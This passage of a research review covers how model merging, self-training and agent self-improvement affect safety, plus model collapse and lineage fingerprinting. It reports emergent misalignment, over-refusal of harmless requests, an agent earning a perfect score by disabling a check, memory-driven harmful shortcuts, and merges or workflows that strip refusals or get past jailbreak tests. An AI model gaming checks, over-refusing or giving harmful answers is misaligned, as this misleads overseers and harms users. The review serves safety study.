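| Mistral (91.5), MAmmoTH for science (64.8) | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 (97.9), OpenBioLLM for biology (48.3) | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral (91.6), WizardMath (80.0), MAmmoTH (65.0) | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The grid results all lie between the scores of the safest and least safe parents, and the Llama 3 merge is much closer to the safe one. These results are less dramatic than the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. The worst results came from searching on skills alone, with a fitness score that did not penalise a loss of safety. With three parents, that search produced a model that answered safely only 49.1% of the time, well below the least safe parent.

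To prevent this, Hammoud and colleagues treated refusal as one more skill. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected refusals from the parents, and searched for the settings that minimised:

error on refusals + 0.3 × error on specialist questions

For Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, this raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 96.0% without lowering accuracy in biology. With three parents, however, the TIES merge was only as safe as the one from the grid, and no merge was as safe as its safest parent. When the researchers replaced the machine-written biology questions with real ones, the search on skills alone reached 89.7%, so poor search data had caused part of the original loss of safety.

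This remedy needs at least one parent that refuses reliably. A model that refuses everything would also get full marks on the safety test, and multiple-choice biology tests would not expose it. Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing all the parents before merging, but *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can prepare parents that each pass safety tests but produce a merged model that fails them.

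### Behaviours that nobody trained for

Developers train refusal deliberately, but training can also produce behaviours that nobody trained for, called *emergent capabilities*. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found that merging has three possible outcomes for these capabilities, depending on what the parent models have in common.

Most of their experiments used adapters that earlier researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Models with these adapters also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored or how to rule the world. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Zhou and Rodolà had a language model rate the answers and calculated the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. They then compared this share before and after merging. The merged change to the weights was:

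ΔW = (1 − λ) × ΔW_adapter + λ × ΔW_partner

In most tests, they scaled the partner to the same size as the first adapter so that λ values were comparable across partners.

Emergent misalignment survived merging when both parents had it. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one, and between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.6, the merged models' misalignment rates were 83% to 96% of the weighted average of the two parents' rates. In an equal mixture, the figure was 95% on Qwen2.5-14B and 92% on Llama-3.1-8B. When they merged a misaligned adapter with one trained on a harmless, unrelated task, about 1% of the misalignment remained.

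This difference fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which averaging preserves what the parents' changes have in common. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier evidence that different misaligned models share a direction in their internal activations, so the two adapters probably push the model the same way. Averaging one of them with a harmless adapter halves that push. The misaligned behaviour evidently falls by more than half, perhaps because the weaker push isn't enough to change most answers.

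A builder therefore can't count on merging several suspect models to cancel out their faults. If the models share a fault, averaging may remove their separate skills and leave the fault in place.

### An ability that merging could not assemble

Some abilities appear only when a model trains on several tasks together. To study one such ability, Zhou and Rodolà used *activation oracles*, adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent oracle was trained to classify activations, the other to answer questions about another model's instructions, and a third oracle was trained on both tasks.

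The emergent ability was finding a secret word that another model had been fine-tuned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà merged the parents with different weights and formulas, but the merged models found it in only 6.2% to 12.6% of cases. The best merge found the word 53% as often as the joint oracle, although it kept 84% of the trained ability to classify activations, measured above chance.

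The merges lacked changes that joint training makes but neither parent contains. As a toy example, suppose one parent changes only the first of three weights, the other changes only the second, and joint training changes all three by (0.6, 0.6, 1.1). No weighted sum of the parents' changes can alter the third weight. The closest sum is (0.6, 0.6, 0), which has 37% of the joint change's squared length.

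Zhou and Rodolà found the same figure for the real oracles on Qwen3-8B, and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate mixing weights for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%, respectively. The missing component alone found none of the secret words. When the researchers gradually added it to the best combination of the parents, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

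The geometry doesn't prove that merging must fail, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. The failed merges are stronger evidence, but they cover only one ability, so they don't show that merging can never create a new behaviour, especially when someone has prepared the parent models for that purpose.

### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

When only one parent had the emergent behaviour, merging weakened it faster than it weakened the behaviour that parent had been trained for. Merging the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B with a harmless partner at λ = 0.4 left 10% of the adapter's misalignment on general questions but 37% of its bad medical advice.

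Suppose the original model gave harmful answers to 40% of both general and medical questions. The merged model would give them to 4% of general questions and about 15% of medical ones. A tester who asked 20 general questions would have a 44% chance of seeing no harmful answers, compared with 4% for 20 medical questions. General misalignment could have given the tester a reason to look more closely, but merging reduces it more than medical misalignment. A tester who doesn't know that a parent model learned from bad medical advice has little reason to ask about medicine.

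The pattern held across four adapters, each tested at seven mixing weights. The trained behaviour survived significantly better than the emergent one in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the emergent behaviour never did significantly better. Most of the other six were at λ = 0.1, where little had changed, or at high λ, where both behaviours had nearly disappeared. Merging with maths or retrieval adapters gave similar results. But when Zhou and Rodolà merged the retrieval adapter without adjusting its size, 10% of it was enough to remove both behaviours. So merging with a strongly safe partner can remove a fault entirely, in which case a clean test result is accurate.

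The largest weight changes carry most of the emergent behaviour, so merging probably doesn't remove it by erasing many tiny changes. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the medical adapter's changes on Qwen2.5-14B, the model retained 74% of its emergent behaviour and 86% of its trained behaviour. Keeping a random quarter destroyed both.

The trained behaviour also seems to be stored more redundantly. When the researchers kept random subsets of different sizes, it survived better than the other behaviour in all 30 tests. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the experiments don't show why fine-tuning stores one behaviour more redundantly than the other.

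The merging formula affected how fast the behaviours faded. At λ = 0.1 on Qwen2.5-14B, a linear merge kept 85% of both the emergent and the trained behaviour, while TIES kept 48% of the emergent behaviour and 66% of the trained one. Because TIES also weakens the trained behaviour, it is not a targeted cure for misalignment.

The ratings are fairly reliable. A second model from another developer largely agreed with the first on which answers were misaligned, as did a person who checked 62 of them. But all the merges combined adapters. Merging whole models also changes parts that adapters leave alone, such as the embedding table and the output layer, and the behaviours might fade differently there. Zhou and Rodolà also had to write their own questions for the financial adapters and consider the medical results the better evidence.

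### Refusing without recognising harm

A merged model can keep refusing harmful requests and still lose another safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Google's small chat model Gemma-3-1B. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two in equal shares.

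| Model | Harm grades correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreaks, nearly as many as the refusal specialist, but graded at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma. This *over-refusal* makes a model less useful, yet a model that does it can still score well on a test that contains only harmful prompts. The refusal specialist already refused 26% of harmless requests, so merging did not create the problem here, and plain averaging reduced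 it slightly.

Choudhary and colleagues trace the loss of grading to the unequal size of the two task vectors. In every layer, the refusal specialist's changes were roughly four to five times as large as the grading specialist's. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not oppose each other overall. But TIES favours large changes, and so favours the larger vector. Where the two models' changes to a weight had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal specialist's sign 73.5% of the time.

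Part of the difference in size may come from the amount of training data, since the refusal specialist was trained on about 262,000 examples and the other specialist on about 9,000. The researchers trained a new refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced the number of large weight changes. With DARE and TIES, the merged model then graded 20.0% of prompts correctly but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. With the other three methods, grading did not improve.

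Choudhary and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, but the evidence is mixed. If size were the main cause, plain averaging should have improved too, but its grading score fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. Scaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging would test the explanation directly, but the researchers leave this to future work.

The merged models may also have kept more of their grading skill than their scores show, as in some cases of merging collapse on ordinary tasks. Random guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%, so most of their answers were probably refusals or text without a valid grade. A model can't both refuse a prompt and grade it in the same answer, so the two specialists' behaviours conflict directly. A safety system that needs the grade would still fail, even if the merged model kept the skill.

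### Answers that break down into repetition

*Text degeneration* is another fault that average scores can hide. *DharmaOCR* (2026) defines it as a tendency to produce repetitive or generic text or to get stuck in a loop. Each repetition can make the next more likely, so a single one may ruin the rest of an answer.

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, looked for text degeneration in merges meant to align models with different human preferences. They merged sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. Some merges mixed the parents, while others extrapolated, moving the weights further in the direction of an earlier change. The merges could cause text degeneration in places even when overall performance seemed to improve.

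A calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 100 answers have an average rating of 7.0 out of 10. After merging, 98 of them improve to 7.3 and the other two become endless repetition, with a rating of zero. The average rises to 7.15, although one answer in fifty is now useless. Builders can search long outputs automatically for repeated phrases. They should generate those outputs with the same decoding settings that users will have, because greedy decoding can cause many more loops than random sampling, as it did in Athanor.

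### Merging as a repair

Merging can also restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning. *BYOL* (2026) describes models fine-tuned for Chichewa and Māori, two languages with little training text, and then merged with the general chat model Gemma-3. On three tests of social bias and toxic language, the merged models scored close to the original Gemma-3, while the unmerged fine-tuned models did worst. However, all three tests were in English, so they don't show how the models behave in Chichewa or Māori.

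MergeAlign applies the same idea to models specialised for professional fields. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) mix the weight changes that taught a model its subject with those that taught another version to behave safely. With Llama 3 models for medicine and finance, they report large gains in safety and little or no loss of specialist knowledge. They also applied the method to programming and maths models from the Qwen2.5 series. Their safety tests used fixed prompts, which do not show how the models respond to someone who keeps rewording a refused request.

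SafeMERGE is more selective and changes only some layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start from a chat model with an adapter for a specialist task and train a second adapter on examples of safe answers. For each layer, they calculate V, the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the version without safety training. They then compare the specialist adapter's change, ΔW, with the part of it that follows V:

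ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), with C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The method blends a layer with the same layer of the safe adapter only when ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE on four chat models, each fine-tuned separately for school maths and for medical research questions. On DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to 12.5–28.3% of prompts. SafeMERGE reduced this to 7.5–11.1%. Accuracy on the specialist task fell by at most 0.4 percentage points and sometimes rose.

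Averaging the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model was less reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut unsafe answers from 28.3% to 13.5% and lowered the maths score by about one point. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut unsafe answers only from 22.1% to 17.7% and lowered the maths score by more than eleven points. These results support repairing only some layers.

The rule for choosing the layers gives the same score to a change that strengthens safety and one that exactly reverses it, because flipping the sign of ΔW also flips the sign of CΔW and leaves the angle between them the same. This may matter little for harmless specialist training, but it could matter a great deal for a parent whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed. Djuhera and colleagues also left jailbreaks out of their tests, and their measures of safety and general ability would not show whether the repaired models refuse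 harmless requests more often.

Other methods protect safety during the merge. Song and Zheng describe LED-Merging, which uses gradients to find the neurons that matter for safety or for a skill and keeps conflicting changes to those neurons separate. Another approach estimates which directions in the weights affect safety and penalises movement along them. Some researchers judge the merged model partly by how clearly its internal states separate safe from unsafe behaviour. This measure may help guide a merge, but the model's answers still need testing.

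### Prompts that adapt to the model

Attackers can try again when a model refuses, so a test that presents each harmful request once may miss important weaknesses. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model may therefore refuse a plain request but comply with a reworded one that gets it past those tokens.

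Ma and colleagues built 120 merges from three chat models, adding either a maths skill or an uncensored model to each, using four formulas and five strengths. On a fixed set of 400 harmful prompts, adding the uncensored model raised the share of unsafe answers from 20% to as much as 61% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 54% on Llama-3.1-8B. The maths skill seemed to make both models slightly safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute this mostly to the way the test scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 48% of the prompts before merging, and both additions made it less safe. The choice of formula made little difference.

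Ma and colleagues also used an automated search to find prompts that worked against each model. On a sample of 50 requests, this raised the rate of unsafe answers from the maths merges of Qwen to between 28% and 38%, up from 10% to 24% with fixed prompts. The Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. With a collection of known jailbreak prompts, the rates were 66% to 76% for Qwen and 22% to 24% for Llama. A maths merge of Gemma-2-9B had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on fixed prompts, at 2%, but reached 60% with the jailbreak collection.

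These weaknesses mostly came from the original chat models. Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers to 64% of the jailbreak prompts before merging, and the unmerged Qwen did worse under the automated search than its maths merges. The experiment therefore shows that fixed prompts are a poor test of merged models, but it does not show that adding a maths skill makes models easier to attack.

Ma and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the parents' weights. They identified directions linked to safety by comparing each chat model with a version that had its refusals removed. About 99% of the uncensored parents' changes lay along these directions, compared with about 0.1% for the maths skill. The 99% figure is high partly because the directions came from a model of the same kind.

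Removing this part of the uncensored parent's changes before merging cut unsafe answers on Qwen from 46% to 18% on the fixed prompts, and from 54% to 36% under the automated search. Maths accuracy stayed the same. But both the check and the repair failed on a model that had lost its refusals through a different kind of training. Only about 0.1% of its changes lay along the safety directions, so it looked as harmless as the maths skill. Merging it still raised unsafe answers on the fixed prompts from 20% to 47%.

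Ma and colleagues report that their repair did about as well as SafeMERGE on fixed prompts. However, their version of SafeMERGE removed layers whose changes followed the safety directions, while the original, by Djuhera and colleagues, repairs layers whose changes do not follow them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original method works with an uncensored parent.

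## How safety behaviour changes over rounds of self-improvement

A merged model's safety test remains valid until someone changes the model, but a self-improving system keeps changing after its test, so the results may no longer apply. Ren and colleagues distinguish updates to the model's weights from updates to the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold updates are usually faster and easier to undo, but either kind can change how the system responds to a dangerous request.

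The score that guides these updates seldom includes safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such scores favour capability over safety because safety precautions reduce performance. It also calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per round, too little for most monitoring to catch, would add up to a loss of about 40% after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). That figure is hypothetical, and real systems decline less evenly. Some quickly became less safe and then levelled off, while one was stable for 50 rounds before it suddenly failed.

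Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in systems that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

### Training on self-made tasks

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two models specialised in programming almost stopped refusing to write malware; their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Meanwhile, the smaller of these two improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a maths benchmark.

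Safety also declined in a 70-billion-weight Llama model and in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. SEAgent carried out unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before training and 55.3% afterwards.

Two of the Qwen models were base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) instead started with three small chat models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero or a similar method, the models refused about 70% to 75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

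Harmful training data doesn't seem to be the cause of the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and solutions from Absolute Zero and found nothing unsafe. They also trained the smaller programming model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with a fall to 63.5% under the original method, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the decline.

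Liu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that self-training makes models lose the ability to refuse harmful requests. They used an interpretability tool to split each model's internal activity into features, and identified those that contributed most to refusals, which were fewer than 2% of the total. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect. They then repeated the self-training with a penalty for changing the refusal features. The models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests, and their reasoning improved as much as it had without the penalty.

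Models protected this way could refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models less safe. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models that had learned maths or programming from tasks with checkable answers. They report that safety stayed the same or improved on five sets of harmful prompts. Their explanation treats a model as choosing between several ways of answering a prompt, each with a success rate g and a safety rate s. Training multiplies the share of each way by a factor proportional to w = e^(g/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting change is:

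change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Suppose a model uses two ways of answering equally often. One succeeds 80% of the time and is safe 60% of the time, and the other succeeds 20% of the time and is always safe. With β = 0.5, training raises the first one's share from 50% to 77%, which lowers overall safety from 80% to 69%. If both ways were equally safe, overall safety would not change.

In the theory, the best answers for each prompt are calculated separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on maths can therefore change its answers to harmful requests that never appear in training. Cho and colleagues' training runs also used human-written problems and stopped early, and Liu and colleagues' training formulas contain no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

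### Learning from experience with fixed weights

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malware, down from 99.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

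The notes also made the prompt longer, which can itself affect a model's behaviour. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the notes' content from the effect of their length. The agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, yet all seven models did worse on each of three safety tests with the experience than without it. On one web test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without experience and 51% with experience gathered as it worked. Replacing the experience with extra instructions of the same length gave a figure of 38%, so the content of the notes matters much more than their length.

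Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes responsible described how to carry out actions, and the researchers conclude that such notes encourage an agent to act when it should refuse. In other cases, the agent had responded safely only because it got the output format wrong, and the notes taught it the right format, which let it complete the harmful task. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household test.

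The decline appeared early and did not reverse in runs of up to 800 steps. Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Agents can also learn from memory to take shortcuts that score well but harm the user, much as an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by disabling a check. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories in which a questionable action had earned good ratings and gave them to seven models as memories. In one test, the history favoured reassurance over emergency care, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In one of three runs, the number of unsafe responses ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response.

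This is good evidence that a misleading memory can cause harm, but the researchers wrote these memories themselves. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had started giving refunds too freely, a problem that a test at round 50 would have missed.

### New tools and workflows

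To study self-made tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. In the second, using that tool carelessly was dangerous. For example, the archive contained a path crafted to write outside the intended folder.

Agents based on eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. The worst model, GPT-4o, had a rate of 76%, which the paper's introduction wrongly presents as the overall figure ("over 76%"). The tool was flawed in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. These results don't include agents that did the second task without a saved tool. Those agents might have made the same mistakes in new code.

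Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked six models to package the projects as tools. The instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. The models refused in at most 7.3% of cases. When also asked for a safety assessment, Qwen3-235B refused in 69.0% of cases, up from 7.3%. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents trust unvetted material too readily, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the instructions discouraged a close look at the code.

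In the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B organised its programming work. The winning workflow made three attempts at each problem and selected one. It raised the score on a programming benchmark from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Selecting from several attempts can remove refusals even if each attempt is as safe as before. If each of three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always picked an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three did, which is 4.8% of the time. This is close to the workflow's measured rate of 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request tend to be alike. Still, Shao and colleagues saw the selection step pick the more detailed, and more harmful, of the available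 programs.

### Repairs that only partly work

Besides asking for a safety assessment of outside projects, Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for three other problems. All the figures are percentages.

| What had changed | Remedy | Safety measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7B base model) | Safety training on 1,000 examples | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
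| Memory | Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | Malware requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | Telling the selection step to avoid harmful answers | Malware requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

None of these three remedies fully restored the original level of safety. But the instruction about memories did not reduce performance, since the agent still solved 60% of its programming problems. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every update for safety before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions so that people can undo a bad update.

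These measures rely on people to choose the tests and notice the problems. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe over many rounds without human input. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that a safety evaluation becomes harder to interpret if the judge model changes too.

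### How much of the harm self-improvement causes

An agent that fails a safety test after updating itself might have failed it without the update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each self-improving agent with a copy that never updates itself. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the agent does five ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. Both agents then take five safety tests with updating switched off, each of which can be completed without doing anything unsafe.

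A failure counts as a result of self-improvement only if the twin stays safe and a judge model traces the failure to an earlier update. If a test does not produce such a failure, another program rewrites the test and tries again, up to five times.

With three models, this gave 720 final tests. The self-improving agents failed 43.9% of them in this way, and their twins failed none. The self-improving agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their twins. Agents that could update their tools had the highest failure rate, at 55.8%. One new tool, for example, removed private details only on request instead of by default.

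The contrast between 43.9% and zero greatly overstates the effect, because the search was for tests that only the self-improving agent failed. Agents vary from run to run, so the search would find some even if the updates had no effect. If each agent failed at random a quarter of the time, there would be a 71% chance of at least one case in six tries where only the self-improving agent failed. The judge should filter out these accidents, but it is a language model and can make mistakes.

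A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the researchers tried in their search. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 attempts only the self-improving agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. Self-improvement therefore probably did add failures, but closer to eight per hundred attempts than 44. Even eight may be too high, because the researchers started from tests that the twin had already passed once.

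Das and colleagues also acknowledge that their design tests the combined effect of all an agent's updates. To show that a particular update caused a failure, they would need to compare two agents that differ only in that update.

The updates also left signs in the agents' written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, one of the three models, caught 56 of 79 harmful responses (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful responses from agents that had updated their tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

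### When models train on their own output

Self-training can also make a model's output less varied, just as repeated merging can make a population of models less varied. *Model collapse* is the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare material disappears, and a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically takes only a few generations if each one receives too little fresh real data.

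Collapse is most certain when synthetic data completely replaces real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in this case for a simple statistical model, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible because some real data can stop errors from growing without limit over generations, but even a little synthetic data can still leave the model worse than one trained only on real data.

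Developers can therefore add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it, and keep bringing in fresh real data. Selecting the training data carefully also helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) tested this on image generators, with a pool of 32,768 original images, 10,000 synthetic ones and 10,000 fresh real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images chosen from the pool to preserve variety did far better than one trained on 40,000 chosen at random, and also did better than one trained only on the original images.

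A person or a better model can also check the synthetic data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without checks, its digits degraded badly. When a verifier rejected poor images, the digits became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data sometimes worked better than the full human-written dataset.

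The verifier also limits how far the model can improve. Yi and colleagues prove that, when a model fits a straight line to data, repeated retraining moves it towards the verifier's own estimate of the line. Suppose the true slope is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate is centred on 2.1. A model that starts at 2.6 will improve until it gets close to 2.1, but one that starts at 2.02 will eventually get worse.

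Filtering can also reduce variety. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes that retraining a model on the outputs people prefer in effect optimises it for those preferences. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such a model ends up producing only the highest-rated kinds of output.

A verifier preserves only the behaviour it checks. In Absolute Zero, Python checked the models' solutions, and the models became better at maths while giving more unsafe answers. To preserve refusals too, developers would have to include harmful requests in the checks or the training data, along with enough harmless ones to detect whether a model has started refusing too much.

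## Finding out what a model was made from

Testers do better when they know a model's parents, because a parent's known faults suggest what to test. A model's *lineage*, the record of its ancestors, also shows whose licence terms may apply, what text the model may have learned from and which earlier safety tests are worth reading. Lineage is only a guide, because merging safe models can still produce an unsafe one.

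Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with adversarial prompts, which attackers optimise to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. An attacker who knows which public base model a company used can prepare the attack on that model first, and an evaluator can look for weaknesses in the same way.

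### Missing and unreliable records

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name the base model on a model's page, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parentage. Some of these may have no parent because they were trained from scratch.

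Even when a model's parent is named, the other information about the model may be wrong or sparse. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the tags and descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent had tags more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Random changes would have left each model's tags closest to its parent's, so fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same kinds of change. The analysis left out merges and compared what people wrote about the models, not how the models behave.

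The licence changed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 pairs of models, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. Yet fine-tuned Gemma models that carried a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A builder who trusts the label on such a model may unknowingly break an ancestor's licence.

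Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model's uses, training and risks. Parent models' cards were on average about twice as long as those of the models derived from them, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests a program wrote them.

### Comparing weights instead of labels

A model's weights can reveal a relationship to another model that the uploader left out or denies. In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights, which control how a transformer relates tokens to one another, in each layer of both models. The patterns across layers had a correlation of 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to rerun the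 analysis.

Their program, modelDNA, makes such comparisons repeatable. It works in four steps:

1. Read 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring weights from each weight matrix. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the program reads the same positions in every model of the same shape.
2. Turn the samples into a *fingerprint*. This includes some of the sampled weights, their spread in each layer, the strongest singular values, and some short lists of weights that the program reads in full.
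3. Compare the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models.
4. Convert the similarities into a probability that the model descends from each one. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls the evidence inconclusive between 0.50 and 0.90.

For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and a download of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A sample is enough because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B with a compressed copy of itself, the sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

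They tested the program on models whose developers had documented the parent models. It ranked the right parent first for all 13 models in the main test and reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small. A program that wrongly matched almost 3% of unrelated pairs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent trials. On a site with millions of models, even an error rate far below 3% could lead to many false accusations.

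### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The same samples can reveal the proportions of a merge. If a merged model is 70% of one parent and 30% of another, every sampled weight is the same mixture. Take the two task vectors from the earlier example, A = (0.4, −0.2, 0.02) and B = (0.3, 0.5, −0.01), and suppose a merged model differs from the base by (0.37, 0.01, 0.011). The unknown shares a and b must satisfy:

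0.4a + 0.3b = 0.37

−0.2a + 0.5b = 0.01

The solution is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which also fits the third weight. A real fingerprint gives about half a million such equations for a handful of unknowns. No set of shares satisfies them all exactly, so the program uses *least squares*, which finds the shares with the smallest total squared error.

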